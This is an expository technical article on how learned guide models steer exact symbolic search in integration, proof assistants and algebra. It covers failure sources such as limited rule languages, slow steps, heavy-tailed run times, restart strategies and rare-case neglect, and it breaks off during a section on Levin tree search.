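# How learned guides for symbolic search fail: slow steps, rare cases and gaps in training data

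## How a learned model guides a symbolic search

Symbolic computation applies rules to mathematical expressions and logical formulas to get exact results, whereas numerical computation produces approximations. Much of it is search. A person integrating a function by hand or proving a theorem has several permitted next steps at each point, most of them useless, and no general recipe for picking a good one. Programs for these tasks long relied on simple heuristics that experts wrote by hand. In a newer design, a trained model called the *guide*, or policy, makes the choice by giving each possible next step a probability. A conventional program called the *symbolic engine* then executes the proposed step exactly, or rejects it if it is invalid.

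The alternative to guiding a search is to let the model write the answer itself. Guillaume Lample and François Charton did this in 2020 for integrals and differential equations, with high accuracy but no guarantee of correctness. In *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026) report that most work to date has instead gone into guiding existing algorithms. They explain that people use computer algebra for its exactness, and even an excellent model is sometimes wrong. A guided system remains exact, and when it fails, it typically returns no answer.

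### One integral through the loop

*AlphaIntegrator* (Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev, 2024) describes an early and unusually clean system of this kind. The system does indefinite integration, which means finding a function whose derivative is a given expression. The guide is a transformer, the neural-network architecture behind large language models, but it has only 10 million parameters. Larger versions brought no improvement. It was trained on 42.5 million single steps, which Ünsal and colleagues extracted from worked solutions by SymPy, an open-source computer algebra library, and extended with more examples of integration by parts. SymPy is the system's *teacher*, the source whose solutions serve as training data. The symbolic engine is the group's own code and has 45 rules, including splitting the integral of a sum, substitution, integration by parts and partial fractions.

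What the engine holds at one point of the search is the *state*. Here that means an expression, together with any changes of variable still in force. Take this example from the training data as the starting state:

∫ cos(x + tan 2 + e) dx

Since tan 2 and e are constants, this is a cosine with a shifted argument, and a student would replace the argument with a single letter.

The program first flattens the expression into a sequence of tokens, with each operator before its operands. The guide continues the sequence with a proposal, which consists of the subexpression to work on, the rule, and the rule's parameters. In the training example, the subexpression is the whole integral, the rule is substitution, and the parameters are the new letter y and the expression it replaces, x + tan 2 + e. The guide produces a proposal token by token, so the proposal's probability is the product of its tokens'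 probabilities, each conditional on the expression and the tokens before it. There are far too many possible proposals to score them all, so Ünsal and colleagues use beam search, which extends several partial sequences and keeps only the most probable. They retain five candidates per state.

The engine then applies each valid candidate to the expression separately. For the substitution, it differentiates y, divides the integrand by the result (here 1), replaces x + tan 2 + e with y, and would solve for x if any x remained. This produces a new state, ∫ cos y dy, and the engine stores the change of variable. The engine does more of the work in harder cases. For ∫ x(4x + log x − 2) dx, the guide need only output the substitution y = log x, and the engine works out that the integral becomes ∫ (y + 4e^y − 2)e^(2y) dy. If a proposal includes a subexpression that does not occur in the expression,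 or a rule that does not fit, the program discards the proposal and leaves the expression unchanged.

Next the program orders the new states by the probability of the steps that produced them and feeds the best one back to the guide. For ∫ cos y dy, one rule gives sin y. No integral in y remains, so the engine puts the old variable back, which gives sin(x + tan 2 + e). The search stops because no integral sign is left. It would also have stopped after ten seconds, the time limit Ünsal and colleagues set for each problem in their tests.

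It is easy to construct plausible alternatives to the substitution. With c standing for the constant tan 2 + e, the integral is ∫ cos(x + c) dx. The search could expand the cosine into cos x cos c − sin x sin c, split the sum, pull out the constants and integrate the two terms, which gives the same answer in six steps instead of two. It could also integrate by parts, which correctly gives x cos(x + c) + ∫ x sin(x + c) dx but leaves a harder integral. If it then integrates the new integral by parts, with x as the factor to differentiate, the two terms in x cos(x + c) cancel and the original integral returns, even though both steps were valid. AlphaIntegrator's engine records the expressions it has reached and backtracks when one recurs, so this detour wastes time but doesn't trap the search.

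### The same loop in other systems

Lean, Isabelle and Coq are proof assistants, programs for writing formal proofs and checking them by machine. In their proof searches, the state is the set of goals still to prove, a step is a *tactic* (a command such as "simplify" or "argue by induction"), and the search succeeds when no goal remains. *Understanding and Improving Automated Proof Synthesis for Interactive Theorem Provers* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a typical round in Coq with five ranked tactics. The first causes an error, and the second runs but leaves the goal unchanged. The third changes the goal, so the tool adds that tactic to the proof script and runs the model on the new state to get more proposals. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a search in Isabelle for proofs about seL4, an operating-system kernel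 with machine-checked correctness proofs. Isabelle executes each accepted step, and other symbolic tools prune duplicate states and states with a counterexample.

In Go, the state is a position and a step is a move. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for automated research, mentions in passing that neural networks surpassed human experts at Go in 2016 when combined with Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its effort between promising and neglected branches. The rules of Go fix every legal move in advance, so a good move is always among the options, though it may be ranked too low.

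In computer algebra, a guide may choose from an open-ended or a fixed set of steps. AlphaIntegrator's guide must generate parameters such as y = x + tan 2 + e. John, Barket and England (2026), in *Replacing Heuristic Ordering with Learned Policies for Symbolic Integration*, train a guide that only ranks 24 fixed integration rules. SymPy applies the chosen rule and checks the result by differentiation. If a rule does not match, the integrand stays the same and the search moves to the next rule in the ranking.

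### Choosing the next state

The solutions in AlphaIntegrator's training data take 8.7 steps on average. If every state led to five valid and distinct results, the ninth level of the search tree would hold nearly two million states (5⁹ = 1,953,125). No search visits them all, and AlphaIntegrator visited an average of 12.9 states on the test problems it solved. The order in which a search visits states therefore largely determines its outcome, and systems set that order in different ways.

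AlphaIntegrator goes by the probability of the step that led to a state. One can also score the whole path. Simon, Eble and Radons (2026), in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, specify a search of this type for Lean, so far without experimental results. If the guide's text for step t has c_t tokens and their log-probabilities add up to g_t, the priority of a state that lies d steps from the start is

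P = g₁/c₁ + g₂/c₂ + … + g_d/c_d

and the search always expands the open state with the highest P. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long commands from losing merely because they are long. But every term is zero or negative, so one improbable step weighs on everything behind it. A state behind a single step with a score of −3 has to wait while the search follows a rival chain of 29 steps at −0.1 each, whose total is only −2.9.

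Monte Carlo tree search softens this with a bonus for neglect. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, use the standard form. They select the state n with the largest value of

Q(n) + √2 · √(ln N(parent) / N(n))

where Q(n) is the average reward so far, N(n) counts the visits to n and N(parent) counts the visits to the state above it. A state without any visits has an infinite bonus, so each new branch gets at least one look before the search returns to its favourites. (Their tree holds natural-language proof plans, and Lean checks the complete proofs that a model writes from them.) *VERITAS* (2026), another tree search for Lean, adds a similar bonus to a learned estimate of each state's value, and builds its states from the parts of failed proofs that Lean has confirmed. Such a bonus can rescue a useful branch that the model underrates. It has no effect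 on a branch that never enters the tree.

### What checking secures

A system is *sound* if it accepts no wrong step. AlphaIntegrator is sound because only its engine can apply rules, and each rule turns an expression into an equal one, up to a constant of integration. A bad guide can make the engine waste time, but the last expression in the derivation will still equal the first, up to a constant.

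This holds only as far as the checker is reliable. Vamshi and Yang audited the Lean proofs of one model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, and found some that compiled and passed the usual scan for unfinished parts but still depended on Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

Ideally, the system would also be *complete*, meaning that it finds a solution whenever one exists. Checking steps does not help with this. The engine tests whether a proposed step is allowed, not whether it is useful. The double integration by parts above, for example, passes every check but makes no progress. The engine also cannot test a step that is never proposed.

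Part of the incompleteness exists before a model is added, because an integral may have a closed form that no sequence of the engine's rules reaches. SciML's *Symbolic Integrals*, the documentation of an open-source project for scientific computing, describes a rule-based integrator with more than 3,400 rules and lists "no theoretical completeness guarantee" among its drawbacks. The Risch algorithm of 1969 comes closer to completeness for functions with elementary antiderivatives, but its full description is over 100 pages long and, as Ünsal and colleagues point out, nobody has implemented all of it.

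The guide adds its own incompleteness when it discards options. A search that tried every applicable step at every state, level by level and without limit, would eventually find any derivation the rules permit, provided each step finishes. Keeping only five candidates makes the search faster but removes this guarantee.

Some guides only choose the order of the work and rule nothing out. Buchberger's algorithm, which turns a system of polynomial equations into a simpler equivalent one, works through a queue of pairs of polynomials and reaches a correct result in any order, so the guide affects only the amount of computation. That amount can vary a great deal. For cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides space into cells where each given polynomial condition is either always true or always false, Shafiq and colleagues show a two-variable example in which one ordering of the variables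 gives 13 cells and the other 89. Both methods have doubly exponential worst cases, so under any real time limit a poor order can mean no answer, even though the algorithm would eventually have found one.

### Five places of loss

A solvable problem often has several derivations, as the shifted cosine does, and the system fails only if it loses all of them. It can lose a derivation at any of five places, and it may lose different derivations of the same problem at different places.

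**The engine's language.** Before a search can begin, someone has to write the problem in a form that the engine accepts. AlphaIntegrator's vocabulary has 128 tokens. It has no decimal numbers, which is harmless because 0.5 can be entered as a fraction, but it can't express an integrand containing a function that has no token. The size of this loss is clearest in geometry. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original system's language covered 66% of the geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiads of 2000 to 2024, and that the system solved 54% of them. The successor's extended language covers 88%, and the successor solves 84%. In both versions, about three quarters of the unsolved problems (34 of 46 percentage points, later 12 of 16) could not be expressed in the language.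 The extended language still excludes, among other things, three-dimensional figures, inequalities and non-linear equations. Translation can also fail, and an automatic method translated 33 of the 44 problems that the language could express.

Better ranking cannot help a guide when the rule it needs is missing from its list. John and colleagues tested their guide on 1,832 problems from textbooks and papers that belong to RUBI, an integrator with more than 6,700 rules. The guide solved fewer than half, as did SymPy's fixed order and a model trained to imitate SymPy. John and colleagues attribute this to the 24 rules that all three share.

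A search can also miss open-ended steps, which is less visible. AlphaIntegrator has a substitution rule, but the derivation depends on *which* substitution it uses, and a search that keeps five candidates discards a good one ranked sixth. AlphaGeometry2 similarly depends on its model for auxiliary points. Suppose the task is to show that the intersection X of lines a and b lies on a circle. Sometimes it is much easier to introduce a point X′ where a meets the circle, prove that X′ lies on b, and conclude that X and X′ are the same point. The engine can carry out the deductions, but the model has to propose X′. Keeping more candidates per state may include such a step, but it also gives the search more states to examine.

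**The model may rank a useful step too low**, so the search spends its effort on other steps. If the search commits to the first step that works, it may never try the useful one. In the imitation model that John and colleagues use for comparison, SymPy goes down the ranked rules until one applies, so it never tries a better rule further down. A search with a queue keeps the useful branch available but explores higher-ranked branches first, as with the state at −3 above. Zhang and colleagues recorded the searches of four Coq tools and found that failed proofs involved far more attempted tactics than successful ones. They attribute this to the models giving high probabilities to tactics that caused errors or led back to known goals, which forced the search to try lower-ranked tactics. The comparison does not separate the effect of poor ranking from the difficulty of the theorems, since harder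 theorems would produce more attempts in any case.

A **step cap** is the longest time that the engine may spend on one step. Proof assistants need one because a tactic may run forever. *IsabeLLM* (2026), which connects a language model to Isabelle, reports that its timeouts often come from tactics that hang, and names two standard automatic tactics, metis and blast. Simon and colleagues set the cap in their Lean design at 300 seconds and treat a step that reaches it as a failed tactic, even though the step may have been correct and a few seconds from finishing. Ünsal and colleagues describe no separate cap for AlphaIntegrator, only a limit of ten seconds for the whole problem, so a slow simplification inside the engine would use up part of that time.

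**The search budget** is the total time, number of steps or number of samples that the system may use on one problem. It can run out even when the language suffices, the guide proposes the right steps and ranks them well, and the engine executes them promptly, because the derivation is longer than the budget allows. Budgets often combine several limits. *PROMISE* (2026), a search for Isabelle proofs, stops when it has exhausted its search depth, its allowance for new proposals or a limit that adapts during the run. Since a *timeout* can come from either kind of time limit, the word alone does not show which one ended the attempt.

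The two limits also interact. Simon and colleagues allow each search attempt 600 seconds, with at most 100 expanded states and 32 tactics per state. A search that ran all 3,200 tactics would have less than 0.2 seconds for each on average, even if the model took no time. Two tactics that ran to the 300-second cap would use up the 600 seconds, and the search would end with unexpanded states still in its queue.

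## Steps that take too long to execute

Most guided searches count steps, but steps differ greatly in how long they take. In *Keep the Proof State Live*, Shen and Shi (2026) timed seven standard Lean tactics on competition problems. A typical tactic took between a few milliseconds and half a second. On hard goals, aesop, a tactic that runs its own search, took several seconds, roughly a thousand times as long as the fastest tactic. Even these goals were fairly easy, because Shen and Shi had prepared most of the problems so that at least one of the seven tactics would work.

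### Why one step costs more than another

Some steps are slow because they make the expression grow. For example, substituting y = x² + 1 in ∫ x(x² + 1)⁵⁰ dx gives ½ ∫ y⁵⁰ dy, which one more rule finishes. Expanding the bracket is also valid, but it gives 51 terms that each still need integrating. If the exponent is 5,000 instead, the substitution takes no more work than before. For expansion, the guide's input is only slightly longer and its proposal, "expand", is the same, but the engine has to write out 5,001 terms, with coefficients of up to about 1,500 digits.

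Simplification is harder to predict because a general simplifier tries several rewritings, such as factoring, cancelling and applying trigonometric identities, and compares the results. Any of these attempts may enlarge the expression, sometimes without anything cancelling afterwards.

Other steps are slow because they use an algorithm with a very long worst-case running time. For cylindrical algebraic decomposition, the method from the previous section that divides space into cells, this time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. If a problem with n variables needed 2^(2ⁿ) operations, three variables would take 256, four would take 65,536 and five would take more than four billion. The algorithm repeatedly derives new polynomials with one variable fewer until only one variable is left. It then cuts that variable's axis at the critical points and rebuilds the space one dimension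 at a time. Somebody has to choose the order of the variables, and as Shafiq and colleagues explain, a bad order leads to more intermediate polynomials of rapidly growing degree.

The example with 13 cells in one order and 89 in the other uses the polynomials x³y + 4x² + xy and −x² + 2xy − 1, and is small enough to count by hand. The first polynomial is zero on the vertical axis x = 0 and on the curve y = −4x/(x² + 1). The second is zero on the curve y = (x² + 1)/(2x). A line cut at n boundary points has 2n + 1 cells, which are the n points and the n + 1 intervals around them.

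Suppose the algorithm cuts the x-axis first. The two curves never cross, and every vertical line except x = 0 meets each of them exactly once, so x = 0 is the only critical value. Every other vertical line has two boundary points, which gives five cells on each side of x = 0. The line x = 0 has one boundary point, at the origin, which gives three cells. The total is 5 + 3 + 5 = 13.

If the algorithm cuts the y-axis first, it has to follow horizontal lines, which meet the curves a varying number of times. The first curve rises and falls between −2 and 2, and the second has two branches that turn at −1 and 1. The pattern of crossings therefore changes at y = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. These five values divide the y-axis into eleven parts, which contain 7, 9, 11, 9, 7, 3, 7, 9, 11, 9 and 7 cells, for a total of 89. Both decompositions are correct and, for many purposes, equally useful. With six variables,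 there would be 720 possible orders.

Steps in proof assistants can also be slow because a single tactic may run a whole search of its own. Lean's grind tactic, for example, collects facts about the goal, splits the problem into cases, and uses a technique called e-matching to apply known theorems to terms already present. Each new fact can contain new terms to which more theorems apply. *Learned Interventions in Lean 4 grind* (2026) describes how this process can grow out of control, so that a choice that looks good at one point leaves the solver with far more work a few steps later.

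Isabelle's Sledgehammer selects library facts that may be relevant to a goal, translates them and the goal for external provers, and tries to rebuild any proof they find as an Isabelle step. In the seL4 experiments of *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, it selects 2,048 facts, uses five external provers and has up to 60 seconds per goal. One round of that system's search can expand five states with 128 proposals each. Running Sledgehammer for the full 60 seconds on each of the 640 results, one after another, would take more than ten hours. The system therefore calls Sledgehammer only after the ordinary search has failed, and only on the 16 most promising states.

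Running the tactic may also be the smallest part of the time an attempt takes. On the laptop that Shen and Shi used, tactics accounted for less than 1% of the time per attempt. To try a single tactic, the usual setup first loaded Lean's mathematical library, which took about 60 seconds, and then rechecked the theorem up to the open goal, which took an estimated 18 to 735 seconds. When Shen and Shi kept the checked state in memory and shared it between attempts, the same work ran 14 times faster on average. The seL4 project has a similar bottleneck in a part called CRefine, where Isabelle needs more than a minute for a single proof step. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation* attributes this to complex dependencies between theories and avoids much of the repeated work by caching. This kind of overhead is the same for every step proposed at a given state, so it doesn't affect which one is best,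 but it does use up search time. A limit of 30 seconds per step, though sensible elsewhere, would reject every uncached CRefine step, however good.

### Ranking that ignores cost

A guide trained only to predict steps learns nothing about any of this. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, train a Lean guide with 1.7 billion parameters by minimising the average of

−log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the guide gives to step a in state s, and the average runs over steps from successful proofs. Time does not appear in the formula. If two successful steps were equally probable, and one took 25 milliseconds and the other a minute, both would contribute the same amount.

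Wang and colleagues' model has a second output, which estimates how much work remains before the proof is complete, and the search uses both outputs. But the estimate measures work in tactics, and each tactic counts as 1 whether it checks a sum or runs a solver for ten seconds. In the later rounds of training, when the search found several proofs of a theorem, they kept at most two, those with the fewest tactics.

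Over the course of training, the guide learned to write proofs with fewer top-level steps, but individual tactics came to contain more operations and more solver calls. Wang and colleagues regard part of this as real progress, because the model also got better at introducing useful intermediate claims, and the final system solved 79.9% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard test set of competition mathematics, within 32 attempts each. They also point out that a proof with fewer top-level steps doesn't necessarily take less computation.

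Something similar happened in early work on variable orders for cylindrical algebraic decomposition. Shafiq and colleagues recount that the first models treated the choice as classification, with the best order as the right answer and all others as wrong. A model then loses as much for the second-best order as for the worst. In practice the run times often fall into a fast cluster and a slow one, and what counts is to land in the fast one. In 2024 Del Río and England trained models to predict the computation time of each order instead and chose the order with the lowest prediction. This could give better overall results, though only with the kinds of model that suited the new task. (The benchmark problems behind much of this research had a bias of their own towards one order.)

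How much a guide can lose by ignoring cost is easiest to see with two steps. Suppose that step A succeeds with probability 0.6 and takes 8 seconds, and step B succeeds with probability 0.3 and takes half a second. The two outcomes are independent, a failed step takes as long as a successful one, and one success is enough. A guide that ranks by probability tries A first. With probability 0.4 it then needs B as well, so the expected time is

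8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 8.2 seconds.

With B first it is

0.5 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.1 seconds.

In either order, the chance that at least one step succeeds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72, but the faster order takes a quarter less time.

Replacing the numbers in the two sums with letters gives the general rule. Trying B first is faster on average whenever p_B × c_A is greater than p_A × c_B, where p is the probability that a step succeeds and c is the time it takes. Equivalently, the step with the higher p/c should go first. In this example, p/c is 0.6 successes per second for B and 0.075 for A. With more than two steps, the same comparison applies to any two neighbours in the queue, so the best order runs from the highest p/c to the lowest.

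With a hard limit of 8.2 seconds, the search can finish only one of the two steps, which together need 8.5 seconds. If B runs first and fails, the remaining 7.7 seconds are too few for A, so starting with B gives a 0.3 chance of success. Starting with A gives a 0.6 chance. The rule that was best without a limit starts with B, so it now succeeds half as often as starting with A would.

This is because without a deadline, every second saved lowers the average time, but with one, saved seconds help only if another step fits into them. The 7.7 seconds left after B are too few to run A. The task becomes selecting the set of steps that fits within the limit and has the highest chance of containing a success. This is a knapsack problem, and its solution can change abruptly when the limit moves slightly. With a limit from 0.5 to just under 8 seconds, only B fits. From 8 seconds A is the better choice,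 and from 8.5 seconds both fit, so their order no longer affects the success rate. A search with an hour left can safely use p/c as a guideline because a few wasted seconds hardly matter, but a search close to its time limit can't.

In a real search, neither number is known in advance. The guide's probability reflects how often similar steps appear in its training data, which is related to the chance of success but not equal to it. The slowdown may also come later than the step that caused it, as with grind. *Learned Interventions in Lean 4 grind* tested models that had to name the right case split in advance, on decisions where a different split would have rescued a failed proof. They did worse than a single random pick. A program with no learning that tried the candidates in random order until one closed the goal rescued about 96% of these cases, using 1.6 trials on average. The paper concludes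 that a learned model would be more useful for deciding when such trials are worth the time and how far each should go.

### Run times without a typical value

So far each step has taken a fixed amount of time. In many kinds of symbolic search, the time varies so much from run to run that even its average is of little use. The classic evidence comes from *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, by Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000). They studied programs that assign values to variables one at a time and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. To see how much luck matters, they broke ties between equally good choices at random and ran the same program 10,000 times on the same problem.

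One problem was to complete an 11 × 11 Latin square, in which each symbol occurs once in every row and column, with 30% of the entries already filled in. Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000. On a school timetable, 80% of the runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not finished after a million.

A bell curve would make such runs practically impossible. Gomes and colleagues found instead that the probability of needing more than x backtracks falls roughly like

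P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−α)

for large x, with a constant C. A distribution of this form has a *heavy tail*, and the smaller α is, the heavier the tail. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, so the average over a growing number of runs never settles down. Their estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.67. (A real search space is finite, so the tail must end somewhere, but usually far beyond any practical time limit.)

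The formula also implies that once a run has lasted x backtracks, the probability that it will last more than 2x is 2^(−α). For the Latin square, with an estimated α of 0.47, that is 72%, however long the run has already taken. *How much backtracking does it take to color random graphs?* makes the same point, that a run that has taken longer than expected is likely to take much longer still.

Gomes and colleagues attribute the long runs to early mistakes. Most problems have a few critical variables, and a run that sets these correctly at the start is short because the others are then easy to set. If a run sets one wrongly early on, it may explore an enormous number of ways to set the other variables, none of which can work.

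A simplified model shows why this gives a power law. Suppose a search tries five options at each state, and an early mistake sends it into a dead branch that is at least d levels deep with probability (½)^d. A branch of depth d contains about 5^d states, so each additional level halves the probability and multiplies the number of states to search by five. This corresponds to an α of log 2/log 5, or about 0.43. The mean number of states searched is infinite because the number grows faster than the probability shrinks.

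This pattern may not hold for learned guides. The solvers in these experiments had no learned component and had to search all of a branch with no solution before leaving it, whereas a best-first search can turn to another state in its queue. Even the older solvers did not always show the pattern. Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tails on unsolvable problems, on some easy ones, or in local search, which repeatedly changes a complete assignment instead of building one up.

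The seL4 proof times are very uneven. Successful proofs took 139.1 minutes on average, although 58.4% of them took less than 10 minutes, 73.4% less than 30 minutes and 80.8% less than two hours. The slowest fifth therefore used at least 86% of the total time. But these times are for different theorems, some of which are harder than others. A restart would be worthwhile if the same theorem could take ten minutes on one run and ten hours on the next, and the figures don't show whether that happens.

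### When to start again

If long runs come from bad luck at the start, it makes sense to stop and draw again. With a restart after every c backtracks, each attempt is an independent draw, and the expected total cost is

E[min(X, c)] / P(X ≤ c)

that is, the average length of an attempt divided by its chance of success. The chance that all attempts so far have failed now shrinks exponentially, and the heavy tail is gone. On a Latin square of order 20, a budget of 300 backtracks left about 70% of the uninterrupted runs without a solution. With a restart after every four backtracks, only about 0.01% failed. The arithmetic behind this is unspectacular. Three hundred backtracks allow 75 attempts, and an attempt that succeeds about 12% of the time is enough.

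The choice of cutoff matters a great deal. Gomes and colleagues tried several on a planning problem in which trucks and aeroplanes have to deliver packages:

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Attempts that succeed | Mean total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

A limit of 16 backtracks per attempt works best, even though more than 99% of the attempts fail. Raising the limit from 32 to 250 makes each failed attempt almost eight times as long but hardly raises the success rate. Restarts cut the time for this problem from 108 minutes to 95 seconds, and they solved two circuit-design problems that the original program had not solved in 24 hours. On a block-stacking problem that showed no sign of a heavy tail, restarts only cut the time from 30 minutes to 23.

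If one knows the distribution of run times, the best strategy is to repeat the best fixed cutoff. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman worked out a schedule for the case where one knows nothing. It uses attempts whose lengths are powers of two, and whenever it has completed two attempts of one length, it adds an attempt of twice that length:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

These first 15 attempts consist of eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8. The schedule therefore spends eight units of time, a quarter of the total, on each length. After its first attempt of length 1,024, it has tried 11 lengths and spent an eleventh of its time on each. This is why its expected time exceeds that of the best fixed cutoff by no more than a logarithmic factor.

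A logarithmic factor can still be large, and Gomes and colleagues found that Luby's schedule often converged too slowly in practice. *Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics* (2023) points out that the schedule can even do worse than never restarting, because the guarantee only compares it with the best fixed cutoff. The guarantee also applies to expected time, and *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) notes that a bound on expected time does not guarantee more successes within a finite budget.

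Recent experiments with language models have had mixed results from abandoning attempts early. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested coding agents with 75,000 tokens per task. After 20,000 tokens, a learned predictor decided which attempts to abandon for a fresh start with the remaining 55,000. Simply continuing solved more tasks in all four settings. The predictor tended to pick attempts that were likely to fail, but mostly because the tasks were hard, so a fresh attempt was likely to fail as well. In *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026), a controller estimates both the cost and the benefit of another proof attempt before deciding whether to continue or to start again with a new breakdown of the problem. On part of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, it matched the accuracy of a fixed number of steps with 28.9% less budget. The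 two results are compatible, because a low chance of success justifies restarting only if a new attempt has a better chance.

A new attempt also has to differ from the old one. The Lean search that Simon and colleagues specify generates tactics by deterministic beam search, so restarting from the same state with the same model would produce the same 32 tactics in the same order. The seL4 system samples its proposals at random, so it could take a different path each time. Repeating a single deterministic symbolic step, such as expanding the same bracket, takes just as long again, so the remedy for a slow one is to try a different step or raise the cap.

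### Choosing the step cap

Like the cutoffs in the table, a step cap can be too low, so that the engine abandons valid steps shortly before they finish, or too high, so that a few hopeless steps use up the time that other proposals needed.

In an invented batch of 100 proposed steps, 90 finish in 0.1 seconds, six take 5 seconds, and four never finish. With a cap of 1 second per step, the engine spends 19 seconds on the batch and loses the six slow steps. With a cap of 10 seconds, it spends 79 seconds and keeps them. With a cap of 300 seconds, which Simon and colleagues use, it would keep the same steps but take 1,239 seconds, 1,200 of them on the four that never finish. A search with a budget of 600 seconds would not get through the batch.

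Whether the jump from 19 to 79 seconds is worth it depends on what the six slow steps achieve, and on what else the search could do with an extra minute. Overall timing statistics don't answer this. In Shen and Shi's measurements, 95% of the tactic runs finished within 289 milliseconds, so a cap of half a second would look generous. It would also cut off aesop on precisely the hard goals where it needed several seconds. To set a cap well, one would want the run times of the steps that turned out to be useful, and a low cap prevents anyone from collecting them. (During training it has the further effect of changing which proofs the guide learns from.)

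One way to avoid this dilemma is to start with a low time limit and double it for steps that did not finish. A step that needs T seconds then takes less than 3T in total, including the abandoned attempts, provided the first limit was no higher than T. Quick steps finish first and slow steps are never permanently discarded, but the search must record which steps it abandoned. A design that marks a timed-out tactic as failed, as Simon and colleagues do, never retries it with a higher limit.

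Wang and colleagues limit each tactic by both wall-clock time and heartbeats, Lean's internal count of the work it has done. A wall-clock limit directly caps the time a tactic can use, though the same tactic may finish in time on an idle machine but not on a busy one. A heartbeat limit gives more reproducible results but is a less reliable guide to how long the user will wait.

When a step reaches its time limit, we can't tell whether it was slow or would have run forever, and no general procedure can decide in advance whether an arbitrary program will finish. A run stopped by a limit is called a *censored run*, and we know only that it would have taken longer. Gomes and colleagues also had censored runs, because they stopped counting at a million backtracks, and they adjusted their estimate of α to account for this. But their solvers were complete, so they knew that all of these runs would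 have ended eventually, whereas a proof tactic is not guaranteed to finish.

The chance that a long-running step will eventually finish depends on the tail of the distribution of execution times. Suppose that 5% of steps never finish and that the others take 10 seconds on average, with exponentially distributed times. A step that is still running after 1,000 seconds will almost certainly never finish. If the other steps' times instead have a heavy tail, with P(X > x) = x^(−0.47) from one second upwards, about 4% of those steps will also still be running after 1,000 seconds. The probability that a step still running at that point will never finish is then only about 57%.

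## Steps and problem types the model rates as unlikely

A search can fail even when every step runs quickly, because the guide gives the one useful step a very low probability. Often the step was simply rare in training. *Rare-case neglect* means failure on cases that do occur in the training data, but so seldom that the guide rates their steps as unlikely. (If a kind of step never occurs in the data at all, the problem is a support gap.)

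Products of a polynomial and an exponential show how neglect arises. For ∫ x eˣ dx and most integrals like it, the right step is integration by parts. For ∫ x e^(x²) dx it is the substitution y = x², and integration by parts only makes the integral worse. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 such integrals, 999 that call for integration by parts and one that calls for the substitution, and the guide has not learned to tell them apart. It then has to give the substitution the same probability q in all 1,000 cases. If these are the only two options, its average loss is

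−0.999 log(1 − q) − 0.001 log q

The training loss is smallest when 0.999/(1 − q) equals 0.001/q, where q is the guide's score for the substitution. This gives q = 0.001, which is how often the substitution is needed. A guide that minimizes the loss therefore gives the substitution a score of 0.001 even in the one case where it is the only good step.

The guide could improve by learning to tell the two kinds of integral apart, since its input includes the x² in the exponent. But doing so perfectly would lower the average loss by only 0.008, using natural logarithms. If the two kinds were equally common, it would lower the loss by 0.69, nearly 90 times as much. Training changes a network most where the loss falls fastest, so networks tend to learn late, if at all, the distinctions that matter only in rare cases.

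AlphaIntegrator's results hint at this unevenness. Ünsal and colleagues tested the system on simple functions with random coefficients between 1 and 50, such as k₁ tan(k₂x). The coefficients do not change the method of solution, and the engine does all the arithmetic. The system still failed on 14.1% of the tangents and 6.2% of the exponentials, but only 0.2% of the sines and none of the cosines. Larger coefficients were probably less common in the training data, because its generator used only the integers from 0 to 10 as building blocks. Ünsal and colleagues did not trace individual failures, though, and the guide may sometimes have copied a coefficient wrongly instead of underrating the correct step.

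What a low rating costs depends on the search.

### Outside the best few

A search that keeps only the guide's k highest-ranked proposals in each state never tries a lower-ranked one, however long it runs. *Proposal coverage at k* is the share of states in which those k proposals include a step known to be useful. Ünsal and colleagues report that AlphaIntegrator, which keeps five proposals, has a coverage of more than 99% on their test set.

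That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a derivation needs all of its steps. If coverage were exactly 99% and the misses were independent, a solution of average length would have all its steps among the proposals with probability

0.99^8.7 ≈ 0.92

and the longest solution in the training data, with 53 steps, with probability 0.99^53 ≈ 0.59. AlphaIntegrator solved 87.3% of its test problems, although the shortfall may have other causes, such as the ten-second limit.

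The calculation is too pessimistic in one way. Ünsal and colleagues counted a hit only if a proposal matched the recorded step exactly, but a search that misses this step may find another derivation. Misses are also unlikely to be independent, since an unusual function tends to stay in the integral from one step to the next. Suppose coverage is 99% on 1,000 problems of ten steps each, so that 100 of the 10,000 steps are missing from the proposals. These misses block 10% of the problems if they fall in 100 different ones, but only 1% if they all fall in the same ten. Those ten may be the only problems of their type, however, in which case the system cannot solve that type at all.

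### Far back in the queue

Levin tree search discards nothing. In the form that Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) describe in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, each state has a path probability π, the product of the probabilities of the steps that lead to it, and a depth d, the number of those steps. The search always expands the state with the lowest d/π. It then reaches a solution after at most

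d/π

expansions, where d and π are the solution's own depth and path probability. (Tuero, Buro and Lelis (2025), in *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals*, use d + 1 in place of d, which makes little difference.)

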